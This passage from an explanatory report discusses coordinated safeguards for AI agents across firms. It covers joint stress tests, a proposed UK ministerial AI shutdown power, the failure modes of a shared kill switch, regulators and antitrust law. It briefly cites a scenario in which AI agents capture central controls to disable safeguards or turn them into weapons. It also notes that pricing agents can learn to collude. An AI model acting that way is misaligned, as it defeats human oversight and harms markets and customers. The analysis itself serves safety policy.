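The three firms needed to test the chain's spending cap and the courier's fraud rule together to find the problem, because none of them would have found it by testing only its own safeguard. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms sharing a marketplace agree to compulsory joint tests in a realistic environment. A firm that doesn't know its future partners can build simulated ones, but the results then depend on its guesses about their rules. According to Breeden, the Bank of England already has experience with multi-round stress simulations,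 in which financial firms learn what the others did and respond.

Testing every combination of safeguards soon becomes impractical. Three safeguards that can each be on or off give eight combinations, but 20 give more than a million. Testing every pair of the 20 would take only 190 tests. In the pharmacy incident, testing pairs would have revealed the courier's suspension but not the wholesaler's decision to stop selling, which happened only with all three safeguards on. Joint tests could also reveal a firm's limits to its competitors, which is another reason to use an independent tester.

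### A shutdown power for ministers

In 2026 members of the UK Parliament proposed a government power to shut down AI in an emergency. The proposal is an amendment by Lord Clement-Jones to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems available to a substantial number of people or to essential services. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer network, and that the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

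The amendment covers several of the choices the three firms faced. Operators would need the technical means to obey the minister's instructions, a secure channel for receiving them, and regular emergency exercises. Before restarting, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Failure to meet these requirements could lead to up to two years in prison. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order. If the government turned off an operator's systems itself to enforce the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

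The text does not mention notice to dependent firms or a list of services that must keep running, although the regulations could add them. The power covers AI systems that essential services use, so shutting one down could disrupt the services the power is meant to protect. The required review before a restart is sensible after a real emergency, but it would make a mistaken shutdown slower to correct.

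ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net". Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, an earlier version in the House of Commons, had sponsors from several parties, but the House had not considered it by early June.

The government rejected the idea in September. It argued that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would do little if they remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This objection is strong for a model that attackers can use from any country, but weaker for an AI system malfunctioning inside a British bank or power company, where a local shutdown could stop the damage.

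In October the government tabled its own amendment, meant to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a government clause from the same month that would give officials broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Such powers could give officials the information about firms' safeguards needed for a joint test, though they would not stop an incident in progress.

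### The case against tight coordination

A shared switch can fail for every firm at once. Suppose each of ten firms has a safeguard that wrongly stops its agents on 1% of days. If these errors are independent, the firms lose about 36 days of work a year between them, and customers of a stopped firm can nearly always go to another. If the firms share one switch with the same error rate, they lose the same total, but all ten stop together on three or four days a year.

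A common switch is also a more attractive target, because an attacker who can operate it stops a whole industry instead of one firm. The attacker may only need to fake the danger sign that triggers it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own proposal, powerful people or the AI agents themselves could capture the central controls and then disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

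Identical thresholds can have the same effect as a common switch. The Virginia data centres chose their own protections, but enough of them used similar rules that they disconnected from the grid together. A standard that set the same disconnection point for every data centre would make this worse. The standards now under discussion would instead require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, while leaving them free to disconnect at different points beyond that minimum.

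Variety among safeguards also helps to catch mistakes, and coordination would reduce that variety if it led every firm to buy the same monitor, with the same blind spots. The layered defences in *Distributional AGI Safety* are likewise reliable only if the layers mostly fail for different reasons.

But differing thresholds also did harm in the flash crash of 2010, when each firm that left the market probably pushed the others towards their limits. A power grid can handle staggered departures better, because operators can reduce generation between one small data centre disconnecting and the next. If the 1,260 megawatts had disconnected over ten minutes, the grid would have lost 126 megawatts of demand a minute, which is much easier to balance. Even then, the second wave in 2026 shows that a large enough departure can cause others to disconnect.

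Loose coordination is probably better for most AI agents. Firms would share warnings, the order in which safeguards act and a plan for restarting, but each would keep its own way of detecting danger. They would use a joint pause only in markets where one firm's exit clearly brings the next firm closer to its limit.

### Who could require coordination

AI firms have no single regulator comparable to the SEC for US share trading. Coordination is probably easiest to start in a marketplace or payment network, which can make it a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues distinguish such shared systems from the open internet, where agents may meet without common rules. No operator on the open internet can stop a spreading failure alone, and no standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint halt. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its halt harmed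 other businesses, so a cautious operator might wait too long to act.

Financial regulators can set requirements for banks and trading firms. Breeden questioned whether existing rules, written without autonomous agents in mind, will remain sufficient, and called for cooperation through bodies such as the Financial Stability Board. But a bank regulator may have no authority over a retailer or courier whose agent deals with the bank's agent.

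Setting binding standards can be slow even with a clear regulator, as the electricity industry shows. Two years after the 2024 event, data centres were still outside NERC's enforceable standards. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the federal energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to write binding standards for them, because it wanted more certainty than voluntary timelines provided. According to PJM, the first standards were due by the end of 2026, but rules on staying connected through disturbances were not expected until 2027. David Souder, a PJM executive, said such requirements have to be in place "before the load comes on the system". A marketplace also needs its requirements in place before agents join, because it can set conditions for new agents more easily than it can change thousands that already trade there.

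Companies that coordinate without a regulator also have to consider competition law. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit supply. A joint halt is an agreement between rivals to stop selling at the same time. Exchanges can make such agreements because SEC rules provide for them.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work need not wait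 for one.

The lawsuit's claims are only allegations, and a joint safeguard would raise different questions. A written contract to stop agents together would be much easier to prove than an agreement inferred from speeches. But it would have a specific safety purpose and could limit each stop to a few minutes, which should make it easier to defend than an open-ended slowdown.

Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance could tell firms that they may exchange fault notices and run joint tests, but it would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing. An exemption would give firms more certainty but might protect agreements that have little to do with safety.

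The legal risk also depends on what firms share. A notice that an agent is faulty reveals little about prices, but live figures on each firm's stock or spare capacity could help rivals avoid undercutting one another. Reid and colleagues warn that pricing agents can learn to keep prices high just by watching each other, so a detailed danger signal might help them collude even if their owners never intended it. An independent operator could collect the detailed figures and publish only a warning level.
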